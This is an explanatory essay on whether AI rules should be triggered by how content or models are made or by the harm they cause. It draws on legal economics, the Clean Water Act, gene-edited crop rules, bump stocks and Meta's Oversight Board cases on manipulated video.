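# Rules keyed to how something was made versus rules keyed to the harm it causes

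## Two ways to write a rule about AI

Governments and online platforms write two broad kinds of rules about AI. Some apply because of how something was made, such as an image produced by a generative model or a model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Others apply because of the harm something does to people, such as deceiving, exposing or injuring them. Many arguments over AI laws, from deepfake statutes to export controls, are partly about which kind the drafters chose.

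Suppose two videos of the same candidate appear online a week before an election, and in both the candidate seems too drunk to finish a sentence. A generative model produced one entirely from a typed description. The other is a real speech that somebody slowed down in ordinary editing software. The videos fool about the same number of viewers and leave them with the same false belief.

A rule against AI-made video of candidates reaches the generated clip and leaves the slowed speech alone. It also reaches a campaign spot in which a model has drawn the candidate riding a dinosaur, which fools nobody. A rule against deceptive video of candidates reaches both of the drunk clips and ignores the dinosaur. But then somebody has to decide whether a slowed speech is a lie or a joke, and how many viewers would have to fall for it, and has to do so within the week. Under the rule on AI-made video an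 official needs a single fact, which is whether a model made the clip. (That fact can be hard to get, too.)

A rule's trigger is the fact that must be present for the rule to apply. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses the word in the same sense. A method-based trigger is a fact about the tool, inputs or computation people used to make something. A harm-based trigger is a fact about the harm that something causes or is likely to cause.

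The words "likely to cause" matter because many harm-based rules apply before anybody is hurt. Under Britain's Fraud Act 2006, for example, a prosecutor need not show that anyone lost money. An online fraudster rarely knows what is in the victim's mind, so the drafters made the offence depend on the fraudster's intention, according to a review on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship.

Some people want the law to use only harm-based triggers. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute calls for "regulation that punishes bad outcomes no matter the means", arguing that technologies and their names change quickly while human interests don't. The Cato Institute says existing law on fraud and discrimination already covers much of what people fear from AI. That seems right for fraud, but this approach helps less when no court can undo the injury.

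### Use and capability

Many real rules have triggers that fall between method and harm. A use-based trigger concerns what a system is intended or used for, such as hiring or policing. A capability-based trigger concerns what a model can do when tested. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) makes nearly the same distinctions, sorting the sources of AI risk into "how it is made", "what it is used for" and "what it can do".

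A program that ranks job applicants falls under a hiring rule before it has treated anybody unfairly, whatever technique its programmers chose. The program's purpose gives a regulator a decent hint about the likely injury, since discrimination in hiring deprives people of a living. The purpose is also easy to observe, because employers know when they are hiring. American state legislators have been moving toward rules of this kind. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported that after governors vetoed or derailed wider measures, lawmakers came back with narrower ones on matters such as how chatbots interact with children and how employers use AI. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) likewise recommends that regulation target use cases and impact.

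The closest precedent in older law for a rule based on capability is the regulation of toys. Laboratories measure the lead in children's products, and US law bans those with more than 100 parts per million in any accessible part. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, offer this as a parallel for AI, where the test might measure how well a model finds software vulnerabilities. Chemists agree on how to measure lead, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that there is no such agreement on how to measure, for example, a model's propensity to deceive. Such a property may also appear in the middle of training, when it is hardest to see, and a law triggered by it would give developers a reason not to look for it. A legislature could address this by making the tests compulsory, but the duty to test would then need its own trigger, which could not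 be the test result.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather base the rules on characteristics of the company, such as whether it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This test concerns who is acting and fits none of the four kinds of trigger. A weakness is that a small company can build an influential model. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek as the example when they warn against ordinary measures of company size such as headcount.

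### Proxies and their errors

A spending figure is a proxy, meaning something easy to observe that stands in for something important but hard to observe. Laws often use proxies. US labour law excuses businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping, presumably because revenue is easy to check and a fair guide to who can cope with the paperwork. The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in training a model) and the 10^26 threshold in California's frontier AI statute work the same way. Method-based triggers are usually proxies, because neither doing arithmetic nor using software to draw a picture is harmful in itself.

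A proxy can make a rule over-inclusive, so that it covers harmless cases, or under-inclusive, so that it misses harmful ones. Schuett adds that this has to be judged against the rule's objective. If the rule on AI-made video exists to protect voters from deception, it is over-inclusive when it covers the dinosaur clip. But if it exists to tell people how much of what they watch is synthetic, it should cover that clip and every other generated one.

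Schuett also scored the kinds of trigger against six requirements for a good legal definition. Triggers based on technique were rated precise and easy to apply, but both over- and under-inclusive. A harmless game-playing program may use the same reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as a system that needs regulation. Triggers based on capability were no better at covering the right systems, because a vending machine and an industrial robot can both move physical objects. Only triggers based on use were not rated over-inclusive.

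That verdict on use depends heavily on how the rule is drafted. Texas HB 1709, a bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025, would have required impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions could materially affect someone's access to employment, banking, education and much else. As Ball and Ramakrishnan read the bill, an employer who merely posted a job advertisement on social media might have had to write an assessment, because an algorithm determines who sees it. The bill's category spanned much of economic life and was far broader than Schuett's examples, such as facial recognition by the police.

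The standard example of under-inclusion in this field is the cheapfake, which is misleading media made without AI, by cutting, slowing, recaptioning or ordinary editing, like the slowed speech above. Paris and Donovan (2019), in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, coined the term to place such material alongside deepfakes, and argued that successful deception had never needed advanced technology. The Media Manipulation Casebook's *Cheap fake* describes a video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi that circulated in August 2020, slowed so that she seemed drunk. Another video with the same false message had gone viral the year before. The Casebook also cites a report that deepfakes were mostly absent from that year's presidential election because cheapfakes worked well enough. Generated video has become far cheaper and better since, so 2020 is a poor guide to the present mix of cheapfakes and deepfakes.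 But slowing a clip still works, and a rule limited to AI still doesn't cover it. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, was addressing this gap when it called Meta's policy "inappropriately focused on how content is created" in a case about an altered video of President Biden.

### The trigger and the consequence

A rule's consequence is what happens once the rule applies, such as a label, a report, a licence, the removal of a post or a prison term. People who argue about triggers often have one consequence in mind without saying so, and a trigger that suits one can be very badly suited to another. In the dinosaur example, the breadth of the rule hardly matters if using a generative model means adding a label that reads "made with AI", because the label is true and the campaign loses little. The same trigger would be absurd if the consequence were six months in jail.

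Timing also limits which triggers suit which duties. A developer can estimate training computation before training starts, but gets test results only once there is a model to test, and learns about effects on the public only after release. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a legislature can hardly require good practice in handling training data from a developer who finds out after release that the rule applies. A harm-based trigger therefore works well for damages or punishment but poorly for duties that someone must perform early.

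It also matters who checks whether a rule's trigger has been met. The same report notes that an earlier AI rule in New York let each regulated business decide for itself whether it was covered, and a great many reported nothing. Outsiders can in principle verify how much computation was used by monitoring data centres, but the size of a training dataset may be visible only to the developer.

A rule's trigger and its duties can also concern different things. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a possible statute in which a property of one model triggers duties that cover the whole company, including how it guards its algorithmic secrets and watches for sabotage by its staff.

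The table sets out eight current rules, most of them statutes.

| Rule | Trigger | Kind | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI-made media that would pass as authentic | Method, plus likely deception | Disclosure |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Training above 10^25 FLOP | Method, as a proxy for capability | Model testing, incident reports |
| US chip export controls | Advanced chip made abroad with US technology, bound for a restricted country | Method and destination | Export licence |
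| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act | Employer has AI analyse video interviews | Use and method | Notice to applicants |
| Boston facial recognition ordinance | City body uses facial recognition | Use | Ban |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effect | Method and effect | Right to human review |
| AI developers' own safety frameworks | Model shows a dangerous capability in tests | Capability | Stronger safeguards |
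| UK Fraud Act 2006 | Dishonest false statement meant to bring gain or cause loss | Harm | Up to ten years in prison |

Few of these rules depend on only one kind of condition. The Illinois act applies only to AI used in job interviews. Article 22 applies only when a decision seriously affects a person and no human made it, so it doesn't cover a bank clerk's refusal of a loan, however serious the harm.

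### Two meanings of "technology-neutral"

The example of the clerk shows why "technology-neutral", a common phrase in debates about AI law, causes so much confusion. It can mean that a law is neutral between AI techniques, treating a neural network and hand-written logical rules alike when they do the same job. It can also mean that a law is neutral between AI and other tools, treating a model, a clerk and a pair of scissors alike. A law can easily be neutral in the first sense and still single out AI.

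The EU AI Act is largely such a law. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, show that it defines an AI system by functions such as autonomy and inference, regardless of whether the system learned from labelled examples, learned by trial and error or follows symbolic logic. They regard the computation threshold as a departure from this approach. They also grant that by passing the Act at all, lawmakers singled out AI for special supervision. An employer who rejects applicants with a biased paper checklist is subject to other laws but not to the AI Act.

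Critics switch between the two meanings of technology neutrality. ITIF's *The AI Act Should Be Technology Neutral* (2023) criticized the draft Act for covering a broad range of AI systems when only uninterpretable machine learning raised new concerns, and asked for a narrower definition of AI. The narrower definition would have spared some simple software from rules that don't apply to its non-AI competitors. But it would also have made the law treat machine learning differently from other kinds of AI, so the law would not have been neutral between techniques. There may be other good reasons to define AI that way.

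Wording that looks neutral can also become outdated. Meyers and colleagues describe a 2002 EU telecoms directive that defined a communications service without naming any technology. The definition covered ordinary telephone calls but not internet calling, which later provided the same service over a different architecture. Companies complained about the unequal treatment until the EU rewrote the law.

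In 2025, the US Congress considered a ten-year halt to state AI laws, which made neutrality between AI and other tools a practical question. The proposal would have spared requirements that applied equally to non-AI systems with comparable functions, as R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains, so a general ban on deceptive practices could have survived. The Illinois interview act was among the laws at risk, according to National Law Review's *US House Representatives Advance Unprecedented 10 Year Moratorium State AI Laws*. Congress dropped the halt, but similar proposals often exempt "generally applicable" laws. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, finds very little agreement among experts on what that phrase means, except that such a law does not single out AI.

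Even that much can be hard to apply. The profiling provisions in Minnesota's privacy law never mention artificial intelligence, but Steve Elkins, the legislator who wrote the law, told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that the proposed moratorium on state AI enforcement would probably have reached them (*How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state level powers*).

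## When a rule about the method does better than a rule about the harm

Punishing bad outcomes whatever the means works well for most ordinary accidents, and the economics of law explains why, and where it fails. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School, who did much of this work, compared lawsuits after an accident with safety rules that apply whether or not an accident happens. The better choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the person at fault could pay, whether anybody would sue, and what the system costs to run.

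Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, extended the comparison to criminal law, injunctions and taxes, and a later book chapter, *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003), sets it out step by step. The law can intervene before anyone acts, as when a city fences off its reservoir. It can punish an act whether or not harm follows, as when an inspector fines a hotel that has no sprinklers. Or it can impose a sanction only after harm occurs, as when the hotel is penalized after a fire. A method-based trigger lets the law act before harm occurs. So does a ban on posts that are merely likely to deceive, which Shavell would class as a rule about acts, because he counts a sanction as harm-based only if harm has happened.

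Waiting for harm has advantages. If officials don't know how dangerous it is to leave a live wire exposed, an injury is good evidence. Victims of car crashes usually know who caused them, and have a reason to report them because they receive the damages. Waiting also keeps the courts' workload down. Most bad driving hurts nobody, and Shavell guesses that a system that tried to punish dangerous behaviour in general would face at least a thousand times as many cases as the present one.

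### Harm that nobody can trace or pay for

Those advantages disappear when the person at fault has little to lose. In an example from Shavell, given here in dollars, an act brings someone $50 and has a one in ten chance of doing $1,000 of harm. The expected harm is $100, so society would rather the person didn't do it. But if the law penalizes only actual harm, a person who owns less than $500 has no reason to hold back, because a one in ten chance of losing everything is an expected loss of less than $50. A $100 fine that is sure to be imposed for the act itself deters anyone with more than $50.

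*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) generalises the point. A party spends x on precautions, which lower the probability p(x) of an accident that would do harm D. The socially best x minimises x + p(x)D. But the party owns only y, and after an accident it faces a lawsuit only with probability q, so it minimises x + p(x) × q × min(D, y). A hypothetical firm that could do $10 million of harm, owns $2 million and has an even chance of escaping a lawsuit would take only the precautions that make sense for $1 million of harm.

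A safety standard works the same however small q and y are. But the regulator can't see how much harm each party could do, so it has to set one standard for everybody. In the model, the best standard suits a party of average dangerousness, so safer parties spend too much on precautions and more dangerous ones too little. Regulation therefore works better than liability where lawsuits are unlikely, where the parties are poor compared with the harm they could do, or where they could do similar amounts of harm. If every party could pay in full and would certainly be sued, liability alone would be best. Between these cases, it is usually best in the model to use both, with a looser standard than the regulator would otherwise set, because the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous parties to take more care than the standard requires.

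Some AI harms have a very small q. Somebody who clones a voice and runs a scam from an anonymous account abroad will probably never be sued. A fake video that slightly shifts the opinions of a million voters gives no single voter much reason to sue. Harm can also appear so late that nobody can connect it to its cause. Shavell's example is a leak from a nuclear plant, where a cancer that appears years later could have many other causes. Other harms exceed y. A small developer whose model helped someone start an epidemic couldn't pay for the damage.

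This shows only that the law should act early, on something an official can check, not that the earlier rule should be about method. Fire codes cover sprinklers and exit signs, but mostly not how much wood a hotel keeps in the basement or whether people use barbecue grills safely. Shavell argues that this is because an inspector can easily check whether a sprinkler is there, and everyone is fairly confident that sprinklers are worth having. Many AI techniques meet neither condition so clearly. An official may be able to find out that a generative model made a video, but that alone is weak evidence that the video will hurt anyone.

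Shavell also concedes that much of this account of existing law is "of a frankly conjectural nature". The account offers reasons for the laws that countries already have, but it doesn't measure whether other laws would have worked better.

### Deciding in advance

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) asks whether a law's content should be decided before people act or afterward. In Kaplow's terms, a speed limit is a rule because it sets in advance how fast is too fast. An instruction to drive reasonably is a standard because its content isn't decided until a court hears the case. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards take more work to use because every driver and judge has to figure out what they require. A rule is therefore worth writing when the same question comes up often, and a platform that makes the same decision millions of times a day has a very strong case for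 one.

Whether a law targets method or harm is a separate question from whether it is a rule or a standard. For example, "Take reasonable care when training a model" is a standard about method that settles almost nothing in advance, while a fixed charge for every barrel of oil spilled is a rule about harm that leaves little to argue about. Kaplow also separates when a law's content is set from how detailed it is. A crude rule fits badly because it lacks detail, and a legislature willing to do the extra drafting can add exceptions (for satire, say) and still settle the matter in advance.

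In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, Schauer (1991) explains why some misfit between a rule and its purpose will always remain. A minimum driving age of sixteen rests on a generalization about age and responsibility, and some fifteen-year-olds are more responsible than some adults. An official who waives the limit for every sensible fifteen-year-old is treating it as a rule of thumb. For Schauer, a rule exists only to the extent that officials follow it even when it gives the wrong answer judged by its own purpose.

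A rule about the method can do better even when it fits the harm less well, because officials who judge harm directly make mistakes too. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), Schauer argues that the two kinds of error trade off against each other. Letting officials depart from a rule reduces the misfit but gives them more chances to judge badly. Rules also distribute power. A police officer told to "ensure safe driving" has far more discretion than one told to ticket everyone driving above 55 miles an hour, who decides little besides how fast a car was going. A legislature that doesn't trust officials to judge which videos of politicians are lies may therefore prefer a rule about how a video was made. For political speech, this seems a better argument for method-based triggers than any saving in cost.

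Officials can also correct over-inclusion more easily than under-inclusion. In Schauer's example, a restaurant has a "no dogs allowed" rule. Letting in a well-behaved guide dog seems a small liberty, but stretching the words to keep out bears and pigs looks like making a new rule. Similarly, a regulator enforcing a rule on AI-made video can quietly ignore the video of the candidate on the dinosaur, but will have trouble stretching the rule to cover the slowed-down speech.

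### A million posts

The cost of a trigger can be written as a sum:

cost = review cost + k × (harmless items caught) + h × (harmful items missed)

Here k is the loss from applying the rule's consequence to one harmless item, and h is the damage done by one harmful item that goes uncaught. A mild consequence such as a label has a small k, while taking down a post or banning its author has a large one.

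In this invented example, a platform receives 1,000,000 posts, of which 10,000 are harmful. AI made 200,000 of the posts, including 3,000 of the harmful ones. A method rule covers every AI-made post, and we assume the platform can identify those at no cost. Under a harm rule, reviewers check every post at a cost of 0.2 each, detecting 80% of the harmful posts and wrongly flagging 2% of the harmless ones. Each harmful post that escapes does damage of h = 20, and k is 0.1 for the mild consequence and 5 for the severe one.

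| Rule | Review cost | Harmless posts caught | Harmful posts missed | Total cost, mild consequence | Total cost, severe consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | 0 | 197,000 | 7,000 | 159,700 | 1,125,000 |
| Harm | 200,000 | 19,800 | 2,000 | 241,980 | 339,000 |
| No rule | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |

With the mild consequence, the method rule costs less than the harm rule because nobody has to review anything, even though it misses most of the harmful posts. With the severe consequence, it costs more than three times as much as the harm rule, almost entirely because of the 197,000 harmless posts. The two rules cost the same when k is about 0.56. Even a weak proxy can be worth using if the consequence is mild enough. The method is a weak proxy here, since 1.5% of AI-made posts are harmful, compared with roughly 0.9% of the rest.

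The bottom row is a warning against comparing only the two rules. Under these numbers the harm rule costs more than having no rule at all, whichever consequence follows. Cheaper review would change that quickly. At 0.05 per post, the harm rule would cost 91,980 with the mild consequence and 189,000 with the severe one, less than either alternative in both cases. Since language models can now do much of the reading, the lower figure may be the more realistic one for ordinary text. (The example also leaves out the possibility of using the cheap trigger to choose which posts get the expensive review.)

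The example favours the method rule by assuming that a label on a harmful post prevents all of its damage. The label has to prevent about a third of that damage for the rule to do better than no rule. The example also assumes that nobody changes their behaviour. If everyone behind the 3,000 harmful AI-made posts switched to ordinary editing software, the method rule would catch 197,000 harmless posts and no harmful ones. Its cost would be 219,700, which is again worse than having no rule. A method rule is a good choice only when the method is hard to replace or the replacement is less harmful.

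### Rivers before and after 1972

American water law moved from a harm-based approach toward one based on acts and technology. Until 1972, the main federal statute relied on water quality standards. If a river failed its standard, the law allowed enforcement against a polluter who discharged into it, as the U.S. Supreme Court described in *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025).

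Under the old standards, officials had to reason backward from the river to the polluters. If an official found too little oxygen in the water, a dozen factories and sewage works upstream might each have contributed, and each could argue that the river would have failed the standard even without its waste. The official then had to show how much each should cut. In *Environmental Protection Agency v. California ex rel. State Water Resources Control Board* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court blamed the old standards for focusing on "the tolerable effects rather than the preventable causes of water pollution". It also blamed cumbersome procedures and an awkward split of responsibility between the states and the federal government, so difficulty of proof was only part of the problem. A Senate committee found in 1971 that the federal enforcement procedure had led to only one court case in more than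 two decades.

The 1972 law, now known as the Clean Water Act, made it illegal to discharge pollutants from a pipe or similar source without a permit, and based the permit limits on what treatment technology could achieve. To check compliance, an inspector now only had to sample what came out of the pipe. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *du Pont v. Train* (1977) that, for makers of inorganic chemicals, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set two progressively stricter sets of limits for existing plants and another for new ones. According to the Congressional Record of the Senate debate, a polluter who wanted to depart from the stricter requirements had to justify doing so.

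Under the Act, the technology determines the limit in a factory's permit, but the factory can generally meet that limit with whatever equipment it likes. So the law shifted from regulating harm to regulating acts, and only partly to regulating method. That leaves less room for evasion, because a factory gains nothing by switching to a different process that discharges just as much.

Like any proxy, the new trigger could catch discharges that did little harm and miss others that did a lot. Pulp mills on the Pacific coast argued that the ocean could safely dilute their waste, but in *Weyerhaeuser v. Costle* (1978) a federal appeals court held that Congress had chosen not to allow that excuse. Rain that washes fertiliser off a field mostly escapes the permit system because it doesn't come out of a pipe. Pollution still fell, and the economists David Keiser and Joseph Shapiro, in *Consequences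 of the Clean Water Act and the Demand for Water Quality* (2019), found that the share of waters unsafe for fishing dropped by 12 percentage points between 1972 and 2001. They credited part of the improvement to federal grants for sewage treatment, so the change of trigger doesn't explain all of it.

The EPA had meanwhile kept some harm-based conditions in its permits as a backstop. San Francisco's permit made the city responsible for the quality of the water it discharged into. In March 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the agency had no authority to impose such conditions, according to SCOTUSblog's *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency*. The majority pointed out that Congress had deliberately dropped this approach in 1972. It was also concerned about the part of the Act that shields dischargers from penalties if they follow their permits, according to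 a Federalist Society summary.

The ruling makes the EPA rely more on knowing in advance what to forbid. A critic told Inside Climate News, in *Supreme Court Puts Another Limit on the EPA’s Ability to Protect Water*, that the agency would need "to know everything about what might be discharged" before it issued a permit. Justice Barrett warned in her dissent, quoted in The Washington Times (2025), that permits might become harder to issue. Justice Alito replied for the majority that Congress had given the agency the tools to work out what polluters must do. If the critics are right, Shavell's theory explains the difficulty, because a rule about acts works badly when the state doesn't know which acts are dangerous.

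### Gene-edited crops and bump stocks

The European Union regulates genetically modified organisms (GMOs) largely by how their genetic material was altered, under a 2001 directive that exempts certain older techniques. In one exempt technique, which plant breeders have used for decades, they expose seeds to radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, then keep the useful plants. Gene editing with tools such as CRISPR can produce the same useful mutation by changing the DNA at a chosen place.

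In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice decided in *Confédération paysanne* that the exemption covered only techniques with a long safety record. Crops made with newer editing methods therefore needed a risk assessment, tracing and a label. A plant with one deliberate change faced the whole procedure, even though a plant with many random changes from radiation was exempt. The court's reason was that regulators had much longer experience with the older techniques, so the novelty of a method served as a proxy for ignorance about its effects. But that proxy gets worse every year as experience with gene editing accumulates, and the definition doesn't adjust for that.

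The method was also hard to observe. The EU's network of GMO laboratories reported in 2019 that a test might find a small change in a plant's DNA without showing whether it came from editing, older breeding or nature. So the rule lacked the practical advantage that usually excuses regulating by method, which is that the method is easy to observe.

American policy since 1986 has been to judge the product rather than the process. In practice, the Department of Agriculture decided what to review partly by method, because its authority concerned plant pests. It reviewed engineered plants if, for example, the developer had used a bacterium that causes plant disease to carry in the new genes. In 2011 the lawn-care company Scotts avoided review of a herbicide-tolerant grass by using a "gene gun", which shoots DNA into cells on tiny metal particles, and leaving out any DNA from plant pests. The grass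 still had the herbicide tolerance that worried its critics. A 2020 rule exempted plants with certain changes that conventional breeding could also have achieved, but a federal court struck it down in December 2024. Canada comes closer to judging only the product, because its rules on "plants with novel traits" apply whichever technique the breeder used.

The EU has been moving in the same direction. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the text of a new law on genomic techniques. It would free many edited plants from most GMO requirements if an authority has verified that nature or conventional breeding could have produced equivalent plants. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides would not qualify. The law would still cover only plants made with certain techniques, but how it treated them would depend mostly on their characteristics.

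Bump stocks are a starker example of a substitute. US law defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger". A bump stock lets a semi-automatic rifle slide back and forth with its own recoil, so that the trigger keeps striking the shooter's finger. The rifle can then fire hundreds of rounds a minute, but the trigger moves for each one. After a gunman used bump stocks to kill dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the government classed them as machine guns. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that they did not fit the definition. A definition based on rate of fire could have covered them.

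### When people object to the method itself

In all of these examples the method stands in for something else, such as dirty water or rapid gunfire, but some rules object to the method itself. Courts in many countries exclude a confession that the police obtained by torture, even if other evidence proves it true. A university that punishes a student for handing in somebody else's essay doesn't have to show that the essay was bad. Laws on child sexual abuse imagery rest partly on the abuse of a child in making it, whoever later sees it.

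People also care about methods that leave no trace in the product. The EU requires a code on most eggs that shows whether the hen lived in a cage, in a barn or outdoors. A shopper who can't taste any difference may still have a good reason to want to know. In *Preferences for Processes* (2004), the legal scholar Douglas Kysar argued against dismissing such preferences just because the finished goods are alike. Wanting to know whether a singer really sang a song, or whether a person wrote a letter of condolence, is a preference of the same kind.

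A preference like that can justify a label even on AI-made pictures that deceive nobody, though hardly a fine.

A rule about method can both guard against harm and serve people who care about the method itself. Changing the rule to track harm more closely may then disappoint those people. The EU's labels for genetically modified food, for example, served both shoppers who worried about safety and shoppers who disliked the technology. Under the text of December 2025, food from the edited plants that qualify for lighter treatment would no longer need a GMO label. Seed would still be labelled, and organic farmers could not use the plants. Shoppers who object to gene editing itself would therefore have to buy organic food to avoid it.

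## Platform rules on AI-made media

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has rewritten its rule on misleading video several times since 2020, combining method and harm differently each time. The original version, which Facebook announced in January 2020, called for removing a video only if it met both of two conditions, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook announces ban on manipulated media* (2020) reproduces. The video had to be edited or synthesized in ways an average person wouldn't notice, so that viewers would probably think its subject had said words they never said. It also had to be the product of AI that merges, replaces or superimposes content.

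That week, Facebook vice president Monika Bickert told a congressional subcommittee that the policy was meant to stop "the most sophisticated attempts to mislead people" (*Testimony of Monika Bickert*, 2020). It didn't cover parody, satire or videos edited only by cutting words or changing their order. Fact-checkers could still review those, and if they rated one false, Facebook showed it to fewer people and put a warning screen over it. But Facebook had just over 50 fact-checking partners, and Bickert put the volume of content at hundreds of millions of items a week.

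### The looped video of President Biden

In October 2022 President Biden went to vote with an adult granddaughter, who was voting for the first time. They exchanged "I Voted" stickers. Biden placed one above her chest, where she had asked for it, and kissed her on the cheek. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a seven-second clip of the moment, looped so that Biden's hand kept returning to her chest, with a sexually suggestive song and a caption calling him a "sick pedophile". Other copies of the clip had gone viral in January, but this post had about 30 views and nobody shared it.

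Another user reported the post as hate speech. Meta closed the report without review, a human reviewer later left the post up, and the user appealed to the Oversight Board. The Board's *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024) explains that Meta's policy did not cover the video because the editor hadn't used AI and because the policy covered only words, whereas the clip showed Biden doing something he hadn't done. The Board agreed in February 2024 that the post could stay, partly because anyone could see the footage was looping. Some members would have removed it anyway as false evidence of a serious crime.

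The Oversight Board criticized the policy much more than the post. In the Board's press release, co-chair Michael McConnell complained that the policy "lets other fake content off the hook". Nearly all the experts the Board consulted agreed that the rule shouldn't depend on how content was made. Editing without AI was more common at the time, since most phones can do it, and it wasn't necessarily less misleading. The Board also thought nobody could reliably tell AI-made content from other content at Meta's scale. If so, the policy's criterion was hard to check as well as poorly matched to the harm.

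The Board didn't want a purely harm-based rule either. It held that preventing people from being misled is not, by itself, a good enough reason to restrict speech, and told Meta to specify the harms it wanted to prevent, such as interference with voting. It also saw an advantage in asking whether someone had altered a video rather than whether its message was true, because moderators are then less likely to favour one political side. This is close to Schauer's argument for limiting officials' discretion. Alteration is still a fact about how a video was made, so the Board was in effect asking for a rule that covers more methods but applies only when the result is likely to mislead people.

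The Oversight Board recommended that Meta's manipulated media rule cover audio as well as video, and content showing people doing or saying things they never did or said, whatever tool was used to make it. It also recommended that Meta label such media instead of removing it. The Board left out photographs for the time being, because labelling only a small portion of the altered ones might make unlabelled photographs look trustworthy.

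### From removal to labels

Meta replied in April 2024 that it would implement all of this. From May it would put a "Made with AI" label on images, video and audio when it detected standard technical markers in a file or when the uploader disclosed the use of AI. In July it would stop removing videos solely under the 2020 policy. It could add a more prominent label to digitally created or altered media, whether or not AI was involved, if the media carried a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter.

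The ordinary label thus depended more purely on how a post was made than the 2020 ban did, because a post no longer had to deceive anyone. The consequence was also much milder. Meta's *Altered Video of President Biden* cites a survey of more than 23,000 people in 13 countries, 82% of whom favoured warning labels on AI-generated content that shows people saying things they didn't say. That question combined AI with deception, so the result is weak evidence of whether people wanted a label on every AI-made picture. The Oversight Board nevertheless welcomed the plan in *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy*.

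Photographers soon complained. Meta put its "Made with AI" label on a picture by Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, and on one of the Kolkata Knight Riders celebrating a cricket title, according to Digital Watch's *Meta faces backlash from photographers over mislabeling real photos*. Small edits with tools such as Adobe's Generative Fill were enough to trigger the label. A photographer who removes a speck of dust with such a tool has used AI, so the marker in the file may be accurate. But most people who see the label will think the whole scene is invented. To a news photographer, it looked like an accusation of fraud, so a label is a mild consequence only if it is true as readers understand it.

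In July 2024, Meta changed its label to "AI info" so that it would fit pictures people had only edited with AI, according to the Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. The new label was accurate for more pictures because it was less specific.

Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports that over 29 days in October 2024, users saw the company's AI label on more than 360 million items on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram. They tapped it about once for every 15,000 times it appeared. No team of reviewers could have judged that many items individually for deception.

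### The video from Haifa

On June 15, 2025, two days into a war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posted a 23-second AI-made video of ruined buildings and smoke. Text over the picture said it was live from Haifa, in northern Israel. Unrealistic white birds flew through the scene. The page called itself a news source and had 161,000 followers. The person who posted the video was in the Philippines. The news agency Agence France-Presse had already debunked a very similar clip from TikTok.

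The post received more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but Meta's systems never passed the reports to a human reviewer. Software put the video in the fact-checkers' queue, but they never reviewed it.

The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* describes the three labels Meta had by then. Meta could apply "AI Info" automatically only to still images, so a video got that label only if the uploader admitted to using AI. "High Risk" was for digitally created or altered media that could seriously deceive the public on an important matter, and only Meta's in-house policy staff could apply it. "High Risk AI" also required evidence of AI use. The Haifa video got none of these labels. The page that posted it was posing as a news outlet and was very unlikely to admit that its news was fabricated. Meta's policy staff examined the video only after the Board had picked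 the case, and they decided it was too late for a label to matter.

In March 2026 the Board ruled that Meta should have applied the "High Risk AI" label to the video. It did not call for removal, since it thought the video was unlikely to cause imminent violence. It also asked Meta to write a separate standard for AI-generated content, covering provenance data (the record of where a file came from), labelling and self-disclosure.

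The proposal was mostly consistent with the Board's objection, two years earlier, to a rule about how people make videos, because the Board was asking for two rules with different purposes. Under the 2020 policy, Meta could remove a deceptive video only if it was made with AI. Under the proposed standard, Meta would tell people where media came from, whether or not it deceived them, and the rules against harmful deception would remain in its misinformation standard. The Board warned that keeping both sets of rules in one place confuses users, since much AI-made content isn't an attempt to deceive.

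The Board had also kept applying the deception rule whether or not AI was used. In 2025 it considered protest footage paired with chants supporting Rodrigo Duterte, the former Philippine president. According to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook*, the Board wanted the video to carry the "High Risk" label, which doesn't require the use of AI, because the altered video could deceive the public during a major event.

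The Board did, however, change its position on feasibility. A provenance standard requires separating AI-made content from other content at scale, which the Board called technically infeasible in 2024. In its 2026 decision, the Board conceded that some AI tools don't attach a marker and that users can easily remove one, but it treated these problems as a reason for Meta to invest in better detection.

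### The accounts behind the page

The Haifa video finally came down because the accounts running its page broke Meta's rules on account behaviour, not because the video was AI-made or deceptive. After the Oversight Board asked who was running the page, Meta investigated and disabled three administrators' accounts, one for misrepresenting its owner's identity, one because it had the same owner as a disabled account, and one for inflating engagement. This also removed the page and the video. The Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* concludes that enforcing these behaviour rules accurately could have prevented the harm.

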